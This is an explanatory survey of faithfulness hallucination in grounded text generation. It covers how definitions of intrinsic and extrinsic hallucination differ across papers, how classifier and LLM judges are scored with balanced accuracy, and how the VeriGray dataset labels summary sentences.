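# Faithfulness Hallucination: When Generated Text Departs from Its Source, and How to Tell Whether a Model Used the Evidence

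## Generating text from supplied sources

Grounded generation means writing text that should be based on material supplied with the request, called the source. For example, someone gives a language model (a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a passage piece by piece) a report, a table or a few search results, and asks for a summary, a description or an answer. Output that contradicts the source, or that the source does not support, is a faithfulness hallucination, although researchers have no single definition of "hallucination" (Brunello, *Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, 2026).

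A reader can check whether the source supports the output by comparing the two. The reader cannot tell from this comparison whether the model used the source, because a model may write a correct and well-supported sentence entirely from what it learned in training.

### Four tasks

Summarising a document is the simplest case, because everything the summary should contain is in the document and a checker needs nothing else. In *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris contrast summarisation with open question answering, where the checker also needs a known correct answer.

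Answering from retrieved passages adds a search step. The usual name is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, after Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words and had a neural network turn each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. A second network did the same for the question. The system then fetched the chunks whose vectors best matched the question's, joined each to the question, and passed the result to a generator, the model that writes the answer. In one version of their system the probability of an answer y to a question x is

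P(y | x) = Σ P(d | x) · P(y | x, d)

where the sum runs over the retrieved passages d. P(d | x) is the weight that the retriever gives to a passage, and P(y | x, d) is the probability that the generator writes y when its input holds both the question and that passage. In the standard pipeline that *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (2026) describes, the retrieved documents likewise go into a large language model alongside the query.

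Retrieval may also return the wrong passage, and an answer can still be faithful to it. *MAM-AI* (2026), on a system that answers medical questions for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, separates retrieval failures from unfaithful generation by testing the generator on passages already graded as relevant. It counts contradictions and unsupported additions as failures of faithfulness, but not omissions or refusals to answer, because these invent nothing even though they are unhelpful.

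A data table has no sentences to copy, so the model has to find the right row and column, and often count or compare, before it can write. In *FreshTab*, Onderková, Plátek and colleagues (2025) collect recent Wikipedia tables and ask models for short statements about them. In one example, a model wrote that the film *Bird* had won the most awards at a festival, but the table listed awards only for that film. Human annotators can mark such errors as incorrect, not checkable, misleading or other.

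Rebutting a false claim differs from the other tasks because the request contains two texts with opposite roles. The response should contradict the false claim and agree with the evidence, which is the only source. A checker that compared the response with the whole request would find a contradiction in every good rebuttal. *Evidence-Driven Retrieval Augmented Response Generation for Online Misinformation* (Yue, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that rebuts false claims about COVID-19. The system searches the titles and abstracts of about 1.1 million research articles, selects 20 by word matching, and then uses a trained model to rank those 20 by relevance. The generator receives the claim with the best evidence and writes a reply. Yue and colleagues want the reply to refute the claim openly, be correct and polite, stay on the claim's subject, and include the relevant evidence.

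That last requirement is harder to verify than it looks. A widely circulated false claim has usually attracted many published rebuttals, and these may well have been in the model's training data. The model could then refute the claim competently regardless of what evidence the search returned.

### Parametric knowledge

Training a language model means adjusting its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. The trained model can then state many facts without a document in its input, and these facts are called its parametric knowledge. For example, Lewis and colleagues tested BART, the existing model on which they built their generator, without giving it any retrieved passage. When they gave it a text that broke off after "The Sun", it completed Hemingway's title, *The Sun Also Rises*.

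In the formula above, P(y | x, d) need not depend on the passage d. If the model's parameters are enough to answer x, the probability of the right answer may be nearly the same for every passage, including irrelevant ones.

Researchers call a test closed-book when the model gets the question alone. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) prints one such case, a set of questions on a passage about Super Bowl 50. The model without the passage gets several of them right, because the game is famous, though it adds some spurious details. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) lays out the comparison more formally, with three conditions for the same model f:

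- the question alone, f(q)
- the question with the documents that contain the answer, f(q, D)
- the question with whatever a search returned, f(q, C)

The paper describes the condition with the right documents as a measure of how well the model reads, since the model no longer relies on memory alone. But the parameters are the same in all three conditions, and the model can still draw on them when given a document, so a correct f(q, D) may simply repeat f(q).

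*IRB* (2026) sorts test questions by whether the closed-book answer is right and whether the retrieved material is right:

| | Retrieval is right | Retrieval is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book answer is right | Redundant | Resilience |
| Closed-book answer is wrong | Augmentation | Hopeless |

A correct answer to an "augmentation" question is decent evidence that the model used the passage, though it could also be a lucky guess. A model can answer a "redundant" question correctly while ignoring the passage completely.

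The concern that a model may answer without using its source predates chatbots. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) withheld the passage or the question from models on popular reading tests. Onderková and colleagues take a different precaution by choosing tables that appeared after the models' training data ends.

### A drug trial as an example

A source might consist of one sentence: "Pain fell in 48 of the 60 patients who took the drug and in 30 of the 60 patients who took a placebo." A placebo is a dummy treatment with no active ingredient. A model might write any of these three things from that source.

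| Output | Comparison with the source | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Pain fell in 80% of the patients who took the drug. | 48 ÷ 60 = 0.80 | entailment |
| Pain fell in more patients on the placebo than on the drug. | 30 is fewer than 48 | contradiction |
| The drug also helped patients sleep. | The source has nothing about sleep | neutral |

Each output is a claim, a single statement that someone can check. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) restricts the term to statements of verifiable fact, which excludes opinions. Real output rarely consists of single claims. "Pain fell in 80% of patients on the drug, who also slept better" contains two claims with different labels, so a checker has to split it. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that splitting has no natural end. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" yields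 one claim per state, but also the claim that California exists. Splitting can also lose context. If the first output is shortened to "80% improved", it no longer specifies which patients, and a checker who looked at the placebo group would wrongly reject it.

The labels in the last column come from natural language inference, the task of deciding how one text (the premise) bears on another (the hypothesis). Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025), in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, give strict definitions for texts about clinical trials:

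- Entailment: every situation that makes the premise true also makes the hypothesis true.
- Contradiction: no situation makes both true.
- Neutral: the truth of the premise leaves the hypothesis open.

Entailment runs in one direction. "48 of 60" entails "80%", but not the reverse, since 40 of 50 is also 80%. A neutral claim may still be true. The drug may help people sleep, and another trial may have shown it.

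In practice, annotators apply a looser standard. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) gathered about 570,000 sentence pairs by showing workers a photo caption and asking them to write three more: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the sample answers were that there are animals outdoors, that some puppies are running to catch a stick, and that the pets are sitting on a couch. The instructions let workers use what they knew about the world. Some allowance of this kind is necessary (the 80% output needs arithmetic), but it is not obvious how much to allow.

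The labels also depend on whether the two texts describe the same event. Bowman and colleagues discuss two sentences, one about a boat sinking in the Pacific and one about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The pair is a contradiction if both sentences describe the same sinking and neutral if they describe different ones. Grounded generation mostly avoids this problem, because a summary of a trial is presumably about that trial.

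"The drug relieves pain" is a harder output to label. The source gives a difference of 30 percentage points between the groups, which suggests that the drug works, but it does not mention whether the groups were assigned at random. Without the placebo group, the evidence would be weaker still, since pain often fades untreated. Jullien and colleagues build test items that pair results from studies with no comparison group with the statement that the treatment was effective. They label these pairs contradictions, but neutral seems to fit their own definitions better, because uncontrolled results neither establish nor rule out an effect.

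Researchers often test this sort of inference on trial reports. *SemEval-2023 Task 7* (2023) uses 1,000 published reports of breast cancer trials. Experts wrote statements that follow from the reports, then altered them to make false statements of similar length and structure. The set has 2,400 statements and only two labels, entailment and contradiction, so it has no label for an output like the one about sleep.

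### Judges

Checking thousands of claims by hand is slow, so researchers give most of the work to other models. A classifier judge is a model trained to take a source and a claim and return a label or a score. The one in *MiniCheck* (2024) returns a score, and by default a claim that scores above 0.5 counts as supported. It merges contradiction and neutral into a single "unsupported" label, so the placebo output and the sleep output above would get the same label. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) starts from a model that gives a probability for each of the three labels. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a classifier that returns a written explanation along with its label.

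An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model that gets its instructions in a prompt. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, prompt several models to return 1 if the document supports a summary sentence and 0 if it does not. They also derive a confidence between 0 and 1 from the probabilities each model assigns to the two digits. Under the strict rule they describe, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful.

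Other prompts ask the judge to score a response out of ten or to pick the better of two. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives templates for both. Its scoring template includes the question and the response but no source. That is fine for rating helpfulness, but it would not work for faithfulness because the judge could compare the response only with its own parametric knowledge.

Judges of both kinds make mistakes, so researchers compare their verdicts with human labels. Suppose people have labelled 100 claims, 10 of them unsupported, and a judge gives these verdicts (the counts are invented):

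| | Judge: unsupported | Judge: supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: unsupported | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| People: supported | 9 | 81 | 90 |

Sensitivity is the share of unsupported claims that the judge catches, here 6 out of 10, or 60%. Specificity is the share of supported claims that it correctly lets through, 81 out of 90, or 90%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (6/10 + 81/90) = 75%

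Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 87% for this judge. A judge that called every claim supported would have 90% accuracy but never catch an error. Its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as for coin flips. Some papers treat "supported" as the condition to detect, which swaps sensitivity and specificity but doesn't change their average.

The imbalance in this example is realistic. Across the six datasets Laban and colleagues combine, the share of summaries labelled consistent with their source ranges from about 7% to about 91%. The accuracy of a judge that always answered "consistent" would vary just as widely.

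### Rewards

Developers can also use such scores to train the writing model. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many outputs, each rated by a number called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. Yue and colleagues get their rewards from a reward model, a second model trained on people's yes-or-no judgements of whether a reply was, for instance, refuting, factual and polite. If the rewards come from a faithfulness judge instead, training makes the model more likely to write whatever the judge accepts, including claims it accepts by mistake.

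## Faithfulness and factuality

Faithfulness is agreement with the source, and factuality is agreement with the real world. A sentence can have either without the other. Researchers have used "hallucination" for failures of either kind, and its meaning has shifted with the task. The word first appeared in computer vision, where, according to Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, it referred to useful inventions, such as the detail a program adds to sharpen an image.

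### From translation to summaries

Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, used "hallucination" for translations "completely untethered from the source material". In an example that Ji and colleagues reprint, a German sentence about the need for more rigorous inspections became a passage beginning "Blood alone moves the wheel of history". Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, call this kind of output detached and distinguish it from oscillatory output, which repeats a phrase. They trace both to particular patterns of noise in the training data.

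Researchers could provoke such failures with a small disturbance. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) tests for them this way using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for the overlap between a machine's translation and a human one. A translation counts as a hallucination if it scores at least 20 normally but no more than 3 after the researchers insert a placeholder for an unknown word into its opening. The paper also estimates how much each source word contributes to the output, and finds that the source contributes little during hallucinations. In translation, "hallucination" therefore described something close to failing to use the evidence.

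When researchers turned to summaries, they began to focus on whether the source document supports the text. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, define a hallucination as any part of a summary that the document does not support. They call it intrinsic if it misuses material from the document and extrinsic if it adds material from outside.

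Maynez and colleagues' main example is a news article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. One system's summary began "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The article mentions Khan as Goldsmith's likely rival, but not as a former mayor, so this is an intrinsic hallucination. Another system dated the election to 2016, which is not in the article. That hallucination is extrinsic, but because the date is correct, they also call it a factual hallucination.

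They also describe extrinsic hallucinations as output that ignores the source altogether, which seems to be a claim about whether the source influenced the output. But the annotators saw only an article and a summary, so they could judge only whether the article supported the summary.

For each of 500 BBC articles, the annotators judged one-sentence summaries by four systems and the journalist's own opening sentence, which the dataset stores apart from the article. All three annotators agreed on an extrinsic hallucination in 63% to 72% of the systems' summaries, depending on the system, and on an intrinsic one in 17% to 20%. They agreed on an extrinsic hallucination in 73% of the journalists' sentences and an intrinsic one in 7%. Journalists evidently put information in the opening sentence that they do not repeat in the rest of the article.

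Maynez and colleagues presumed that the journalists' additions were true. They checked the systems' additions in a second round, in which annotators could consult Wikipedia and Google, and found that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. An unsupported statement was therefore much more likely to be false if a system wrote it than if a journalist did. The 90% figure describes systems from 2020 and shouldn't be applied to current ones, which are far stronger.

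Ji and colleagues kept the two names but changed the test. For them, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one is a statement that the source neither supports nor contradicts. The two types match the labels "contradiction" and "neutral" from natural language inference. If an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019, a summary that gives 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. If an article on COVID-19 vaccines does not mention China, a summary that says China started clinical trials contains an extrinsic one. The new test reclassifies some errors. The article about Goldsmith does not rule out that Khan had once been mayor, so that error is intrinsic for Maynez and colleagues but extrinsic for Ji and colleagues.

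### Factuality hallucination

These definitions require a source text, and people often ask a chatbot questions without supplying one. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, argue that these models' errors are mostly factual, and divide hallucination into two main types with five subtypes.

| Type | Subtype | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Factual contradiction | Thomas Edison developed the first practical telephone. |
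| Factuality | Factual fabrication | The building of the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed. |
| Faithfulness | Instruction inconsistency | The user wants "What is the capital of France?" in Spanish, and the model answers the question instead. |
| Faithfulness | Context inconsistency | A passage places the origin of the Nile in the Great Lakes region, and the summary places it in mountain ranges. |
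| Faithfulness | Logical inconsistency | The model correctly gets 2x = 8, then concludes that x = 3. |

Only context inconsistency involves comparing the output with a source. "The capital of France is Paris" is true and contradicts nothing, but it is not what the user wanted. The algebra mistake is a conflict between two lines of the output. A "faithfulness hallucination" rate based on this wider definition could therefore include arithmetic errors.

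*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still uses this split. Recent papers tend to define faithfulness more narrowly, judging output only against the source. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) counts output as unfaithful if it contradicts, ignores or fabricates information relative to the context. *HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026) counts content as unfaithful if the input does not support it, "even if it is factually correct".

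### Different meanings of "extrinsic"

Huang and colleagues also reworded the definitions of the older terms. In one passage, they define an extrinsic hallucination as a statement that neither the source nor an external knowledge base can verify. Under that definition, the date 2016 would no longer qualify, because an encyclopedia can confirm it.

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, redefine extrinsic hallucination more radically, as output that is inconsistent with the training data. They object that Huang and colleagues confuse hallucination with factuality. Factuality requires an outside authority on what is true, whereas hallucination, in their view, concerns only what the model had access to. For example, a model whose training data end in September 2023 might give Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. After the 2024 Paris games this answer is false, but it is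 not a hallucination because it agrees with the training data.

Outsiders can seldom inspect a model's training data. Bang and colleagues get around this by drawing questions from Wikipedia, which they assume the model has seen, and by asking about things that do not exist. Their definition of intrinsic hallucination matters more for grounded generation, since it takes in everything that the input does not support. This is how the correct date in the Goldsmith summary would fare:

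| | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | The date 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | Misuses material from the document | Brings in outside material | Extrinsic |
| Ji and colleagues | Contradicts the source | The source neither supports nor contradicts it | Extrinsic |
| Huang and colleagues | Contradicts the source | Neither the source nor a knowledge base can verify it | Neither |
| Bang and colleagues | Contradicts the input or lacks support in it | Inconsistent with the training data | Intrinsic |

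*Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) makes the distinction in yet another way, by whether a checker needs anything beyond the input and the output.

The confusion extends to human evaluations, which people treat as the gold standard. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò et al., 2025) reviewed 64 human evaluations of hallucination. Most compared the output with the source, and only seven papers checked it against outside knowledge. For 11 papers, the reviewers could not tell what the annotators had checked against. Papers were also generally vague about whether a statement had to contradict the source or merely lack support to count as a hallucination. An "extrinsic hallucination rate" therefore means little unless the paper defines it, and "contradicted" and "unsupported" are safer terms.

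### True or false, supported or unsupported

Suppose a source contains one correct sentence and one wrong one: "Water boils at 100 °C at sea level. It has a strong smell."

| | The source supports it | The source does not support it |
|---|---|---|
| True | Water boils at 100 °C at sea level. | Water has no smell. Water freezes at 0 °C. |
| False | Water has a strong smell. | Water boils at 50 °C at sea level. Ice sinks in water. |

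The table's columns separate faithful statements from unfaithful ones, and its rows separate factual statements from nonfactual ones. In each right-hand cell, the first statement contradicts the source and the second adds information the source doesn't contain.

Suppose a source document says that water has a strong smell. An answer that repeats this is faithful but false, while an answer that water has no smell is true but unfaithful. In a similar example from Bang and colleagues, a document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, the user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. Whether a model should follow a false document is a separate question.

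Making a model more factual can move its answers from the lower left cell to the upper right. *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?* (2024) finds that methods for improving factuality can make models less faithful to the context. In one of its cases, the context says German is the official language of the United States, so the faithful answer is "German". One unfaithful answer is "English". Another gives German as the answer based on the context, then adds that this is incorrect. The paper classes this second answer as "denying context", although its first half reports the context accurately and its second half keeps the reader from being misled.

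### Reference worlds

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, try to bring all these uses under one definition. They argue that anyone who calls an output a hallucination is already assuming some standard of truth, and should spell it out. Their definition has four parts:

- The reference world W fixes what counts as true for the task. It consists of possible states, possible histories (such as instructions and earlier dialogue) and rules about which combinations are allowed. A document, a database or a chess position can serve.
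- The view function V picks out the part of W that is available for a given input x.
- The conflict policy P settles which information wins when two pieces disagree.
- The truth function T takes a claim c and returns true, false or unknown, given W, P and x.

If C(y) is the set of claims in an output y, then

y hallucinates if and only if T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in C(y).

Liu and colleagues open with an example in which a model receives the passage "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and is asked where Holmes lives. It answers that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address. If the reference world is the passage and the policy gives the passage priority, "has no real address" is false and the answer is a hallucination. The claim that Holmes is fictional is unknown in that world, because the passage contains no information about it. If the reference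 world is the real one, "has no real address" is true and there is no hallucination. The definition doesn't specify which world to use, but it makes clear what two people who disagree about the answer are disagreeing about.

In their retrieval example, a user writes that Freedonia lies on the east coast above New York, and asks for its capital. The search returns a document describing Freedonia as a fictional country from the 1933 film *Duck Soup*, with no real capital. The model replies that the capital is Freedstadt, on the eastern coast, and that two million people live in Freedonia. The reference world is the whole document collection plus general knowledge, the view includes the retrieved document, and the policy ranks retrieved documents above both the model's memory and the user's premise. Liu and colleagues label the three claims as follows:

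| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The capital of Freedonia is Freedstadt. | false |
| Freedstadt is on the eastern coast. | false |
| Freedonia has two million people. | unknown |

The answer is a hallucination because of the first two claims. The third label looks odd, though, because Liu and colleagues judge the capital against the real world, where Freedonia has none, but the population against the world of the film, where nobody knows it. The claim about the population should also be false by the standard they apply to the capital.

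Even if "unknown" is right, it means that an unsupported claim may not count as a hallucination. If the model had written only that Freedonia has two million people, its answer would contain no false claim and so no hallucination, even though nothing in the retrieved document supports it. The same is true if the model summarizes a trial report as "The drug also helped patients sleep" when the report does not mention sleep.

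Researchers who study summaries reject such claims. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang and colleagues instruct the judging model to reject any sentence that adds information not in the source, and to reject when in doubt. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning over a supplied text, lists the same fault first among its example errors. Extrinsic hallucinations were also much more common than intrinsic ones in the data of Maynez and colleagues. Some of the extrinsic ones contradict the article (one summary calls Goldsmith "Nigel"), but the new definition would presumably not count many of the others as hallucinations. Liu and colleagues say that this definition subsumes the earlier ones. It does not do so on this point, although they concede that unknown claims may need their own rules.

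#### Can a complete source close the gap?

Their summarisation example, which uses an article about a company's earnings, contains a possible repair. One rule of the reference world is that the article is "a complete and authoritative description of the events". If the article is complete, whatever it leaves out did not happen, so an unsupported addition is false rather than unknown. Liu and colleagues do not use the rule this way, since both false claims in the example directly contradict the article.

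The repair works for "The drug also helped patients sleep". But it counts "The drug did not help patients sleep" as true, though the trial report supports neither claim. A summary could deny side effects, deaths or conflicts of interest that the report never mentions, and every denial would also count as true. Such denials may be more dangerous than invented benefits because they reassure readers.

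A truth function that returned "false" for everything the source leaves out, including denials, would measure support rather than truth. If the source has no information on whether a drug helps patients sleep, the function would mark both "the drug helps patients sleep" and "the drug does not help patients sleep" as false. A statement and its negation cannot both be false, even when the source supports neither.

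Changing the claims rather than the world seems to be a better repair. People read a summary as a report of what is in the document, so "The drug helped patients sleep" means "According to the trial report, the drug helped patients sleep". If the trial report has nothing about sleep, that claim is false, and so is "According to the trial report, the drug did not help patients sleep". Liu and colleagues' framework allows this repair because it lets whoever designs the evaluation decide how to extract claims. The designer must then decide which sentences report what is in the source, which may be unclear in a chatbot's reply.

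The benchmark in *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) is built on the paper's own definition but already goes beyond it in practice. It uses simulated environments in which a program tracks the whole state. Some questions concern things the model could not have observed, such as a room it never saw, and the right answer is that the model cannot tell. A definite guess about the room's contents could be true in the reference world, but the benchmark still counts it as a failure.

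### True additions that the source does not support

The remaining cell of the table, the upper right, includes statements like "Water freezes at 0 °C", which are true and do not contradict the source. The argument for calling them failures is that someone who asks for a summary of a trial report wants to know what is in the report, so the report should determine what the summary says. Readers assume that they could find each sentence's content there. If they look for an addition, they won't find it, and they can't tell whether it came from the model's training data or was made up, so for them it is a matter of luck whether it is true.

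Maynez and colleagues argue that a summary need not be limited to its source, because people draw on what they know when they write summaries, and a good sports report reflects an understanding of the game. They accept additions that are true and improve the summary, but acknowledge that researchers have reached no consensus. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (2022) calls true additions usually beneficial in tasks such as dialogue. Ji and colleagues find that researchers tolerate very little hallucination in summaries and descriptions of tables but more in conversation, where the reply should also be engaging. The source's authority therefore depends on the request. It is nearly complete when a user asks "What did this trial find?" but a good deal weaker when the request is "Help me understand this trial."

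Readers may also welcome background. The BBC's journalists went beyond the article in most of their opening sentences, and a reader who learns from one of them that the election is in 2016 has no reason to complain. This objection is strong for general knowledge of that sort but weaker when the addition concerns the source's own subject. Suppose another trial did show that the drug improves sleep, and a model includes this in its summary of the pain trial without saying where it came from. The sentence is true of the drug, but the reader will credit the pain trial with a result it never produced. Maynez and colleagues also support the value of background with examples rather than a study of readers.

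Readers can check untraceable additions against other sources, as the annotators did with Wikipedia and Google, and a fact such as the year of an election takes seconds to check. But readers first have to find the additions by comparing the whole summary with the document, which defeats the purpose of having a summary. How much this matters depends on how often the additions are wrong. At the error rate that Maynez and colleagues measured, an untraceable addition was almost useless. If a system's additions were nearly always right, many readers would probably trust them as they trust a good journalist's. Better models therefore weaken the part of the argument about tracing, but not the part about authority, since a model that knows more is still answering a question about the document.

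A model can avoid much of the dispute by telling the reader what it has added, as in "The article does not give the year, but the election was in 2016." A judge using the prompt in *Averaging Bias* would apparently still reject this sentence, because it contains information that the article lacks. With only two labels, a judge gives a marked and correct addition the same verdict as an invented one. FaithBench, a benchmark of summaries, has a separate "benign" label for additions that a reader would accept.

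## What counts as inconsistent with the source

A label such as FaithBench's "benign" depends on who applies it, because readers differ in what they know and accept. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter test based on whether a sentence follows from the document alone or only with outside knowledge.

### Six categories

Let D be the document, E world knowledge from outside the document, and s a sentence in the summary. The symbol ⊨ means "entails", ⊭ means "does not entail", ¬s is the negation of s, and D ∪ E is the document and outside knowledge combined. Ding and colleagues treat knowledge of the language as part of the document, so E contains only facts about the world.

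| Category | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | The document entails the sentence and contains an equivalent of every event, relation and state in it | D ⊨ s, with an equivalent in D for each part of s |
| Implicitly supported | The document entails the sentence but lacks an equivalent for some part of it | D ⊨ s, but not explicitly supported |
| Contradicting | The document entails that the sentence is false | D ⊨ ¬s |
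| Fabricated | The document leaves the sentence open, and outside knowledge does not establish it either | D ⊭ s, D ⊭ ¬s, D ∪ E ⊭ s |
| Out-dependent | The document entails the sentence only in combination with outside knowledge | D ⊭ s, D ∪ E ⊨ s |
| Ambiguous | The text has several readings, which fall into different categories | (none) |

A further label covers sentences with no factual content, such as an offer to tell the reader more.

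In the paper's best-known example, an article reports that Jack Nicklaus first wore a green jacket in 1963, younger than anyone before him, and earned his sixth in 1986. According to one summary, he has won the Masters Tournament six times. That follows only if the reader knows that the Masters champion receives a green jacket, so the sentence is out-dependent. The same article reports that five holes-in-one in a day tied a record. According to another summary, the golfer Camilo Villegas tied the record with his two holes-in-one. That claim is fabricated.

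In an article about a title fight, José Aldo is defending his belt for the eighth time, against Conor McGregor. A summary that calls it McGregor's eighth defence contradicts the article. A summary can also make a claim that its source supports only implicitly. One article mentions that Eugene and, earlier, Osaka were each awarded a world championships without a bidding process. The summary says Eugene's award was "not the first time" this had happened, which the article entails but does not state.

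The ambiguous example concerns a chemical plant originally planned for Xiamen. According to the article, the plan provoked a backlash in 2007 and the local government then moved the plant. In the summary, the plant "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The article explicitly supports the date if "in 2007" refers to the protests, but the date is fabricated if it refers to the move, which the article doesn't date. Ding and colleagues record both labels.

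### The VeriGray dataset

Ding and colleagues used these categories to label 412 summaries (2,044 sentences) and called the result VeriGray. They took documents and existing summaries from FaithBench, discarded the old labels, and added summaries by three newer models, including GPT-5. Two graduate students who had published on trustworthy AI labelled the sentences. They had to cite a reliable web page for each out-dependent sentence and evidence from the document for each unfaithful one.

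The second annotator reviewed the first one's labels. Five language models then checked the sentences that the annotators had not marked as out-dependent or ambiguous, and the annotators rechecked those where any model disagreed. Mistakes are hard to avoid even with this much checking. Ding and colleagues thank a colleague for correcting dozens of labels, and they updated their results in December 2025 after such corrections.

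The document supported 74% of the sentences, 61% explicitly and 13% implicitly. About 15% contradicted it or were fabricated, 9% were labeled "out-dependent", and fewer than 1% were ambiguous. Contradictions and fabrications made up about 6% of sentences from GPT-5, 3% from the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 32% from the small model Qwen3-8B. Stronger models have since replaced all three.

Another 16% of GPT-5's sentences were out-dependent or ambiguous. A checker that accepted all of these would report an error rate of about 6%, and one that rejected them all would report about 22%. How a checker treats these sentences therefore affects the result more than the errors that everyone agrees on.

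For their main test of automatic detectors, Ding and colleagues excluded the grey-area sentences and had the detectors judge whether each remaining sentence was faithful. The best detector, GPT-5 with access to web pages, reached a balanced accuracy of 83.6% and caught 72% of the unfaithful sentences. MiniCheck, the small classifier, reached 60.8%, where guessing would give 50%, and caught about a quarter. GPT-5 had the advantage of using the same web pages the annotators had collected. It was also one of the models that had disagreed with the annotators' labels, which led the annotators to review them.

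When the language models had to choose among all the categories, they missed most out-dependent sentences and usually labeled them supported. Ding and colleagues suspect that the models implicitly use their parametric knowledge to fill in what the source leaves out. If so, a model judging a text can, like a model writing one, draw on memory while appearing to rely on the document.

The "explicitly supported" category was more useful. GPT-5 with web pages put over 60% of the sentences in it, and fewer than 4% of those were unfaithful. A publisher could accept such sentences automatically and have people check the rest.

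### How much outside knowledge to allow

The definition of "out-dependent" has a serious flaw if E contains every true fact. Suppose a summary of a drug trial includes "Water freezes at 0 °C". The trial report does not entail this, but E does, so D ∪ E does too. The sentence is out-dependent, like the one about the green jacket, although it has nothing to do with the trial. Any true sentence that the document does not entail would get this label. Only truth would then separate "out-dependent" sentences from "fabricated" ones, so a definition of faithfulness would depend on factuality.

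In practice, E was whatever two students could find with a search engine, so the label depends on how thoroughly they searched. For example, "The drug also helped patients sleep" would be labeled fabricated unless they found another trial that showed it.

Requiring that the outside knowledge not entail the sentence by itself is not enough. The green jacket passes this test, because the fact that Masters champions receive green jackets implies nothing about Nicklaus until the article is added. But the test also lets the trial report support the sentence "Water freezes at 0 °C." The statement "Either the trial report is wrong or water freezes at 0 °C" is true, so it belongs to E. It does not entail that water freezes at 0 °C by itself, but it does in combination with the report. Anyone can construct a statement like this for any true sentence, so the limit has to be on the kind of knowledge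 allowed.

The strictest limit on outside knowledge would allow only knowledge of the language, but it is often unclear what that includes. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, list "H₂O stands for water" as knowledge from outside the document, though many people would call it vocabulary. Very strict systems can also be unhelpful. Tay (2025), in *When is a Hallucination Not a Hallucination?*, gave Google's NotebookLM a single sentence saying that Lee Kuan Yew was prime minister of Singapore from 1959, and asked whether he was born before then. NotebookLM failed to conclude that he was, even when Tay changed the dates so that a "no" would mean Lee became prime minister before he was born.

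A looser limit would allow whatever the intended reader already knows. Tay points out that what is common knowledge to an expert may be unfamiliar to everyone else, so the same sentence could be faithful in a medical journal and unfaithful in a newspaper. That may be right, but a benchmark that used this limit would have to specify its intended readers.

A third option is to allow general facts and conventions but no new facts about the people and events in the document. This rule accepts the green jacket and rejects the result from another sleep trial. It would also reject some details that most readers would welcome. One summary in the paper dates a Booker Prize shortlist to 2014, when the document says only that it is the prize's 46th year, and working out the date requires a particular fact about the prize. Still, this option seems to be the best of the three, especially if annotators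 cite the fact they used, as they did for VeriGray. Others can then see the missing step and decide whether to allow it.

#### When the source is wrong

Ding and colleagues also assume that D and E never contradict each other. Without that assumption, the categories overlap. For example, the document from earlier says water has a strong smell. If a summary says water has no smell, the document entails that the summary is false, so the summary is contradicting. But E entails that the summary is true, so it also meets the definition of out-dependent. And because a contradiction entails everything in standard logic, a single factual error in the document would make D ∪ E entail every sentence, and no sentence could be fabricated.

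Human annotators don't reason this way and would presumably label the sentence "contradicting". But the definitions don't include a rule for such cases, and news articles do contain errors and go out of date.

Outside knowledge can keep a sentence from being classed as "fabricated", but it cannot be used to class one as "contradicting". Suppose a summary said that Nicklaus never won the Masters. Only readers who know that the Masters winner receives a green jacket would see a conflict with the article, so under the definitions the sentence counts as fabricated.

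### The generic hearer

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) propose a framework called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS) in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A source P supports a sentence s if a "generic hearer", an imagined reader, would affirm "According to P, s" with a chosen level of confidence. This test lets them avoid defining outside knowledge.

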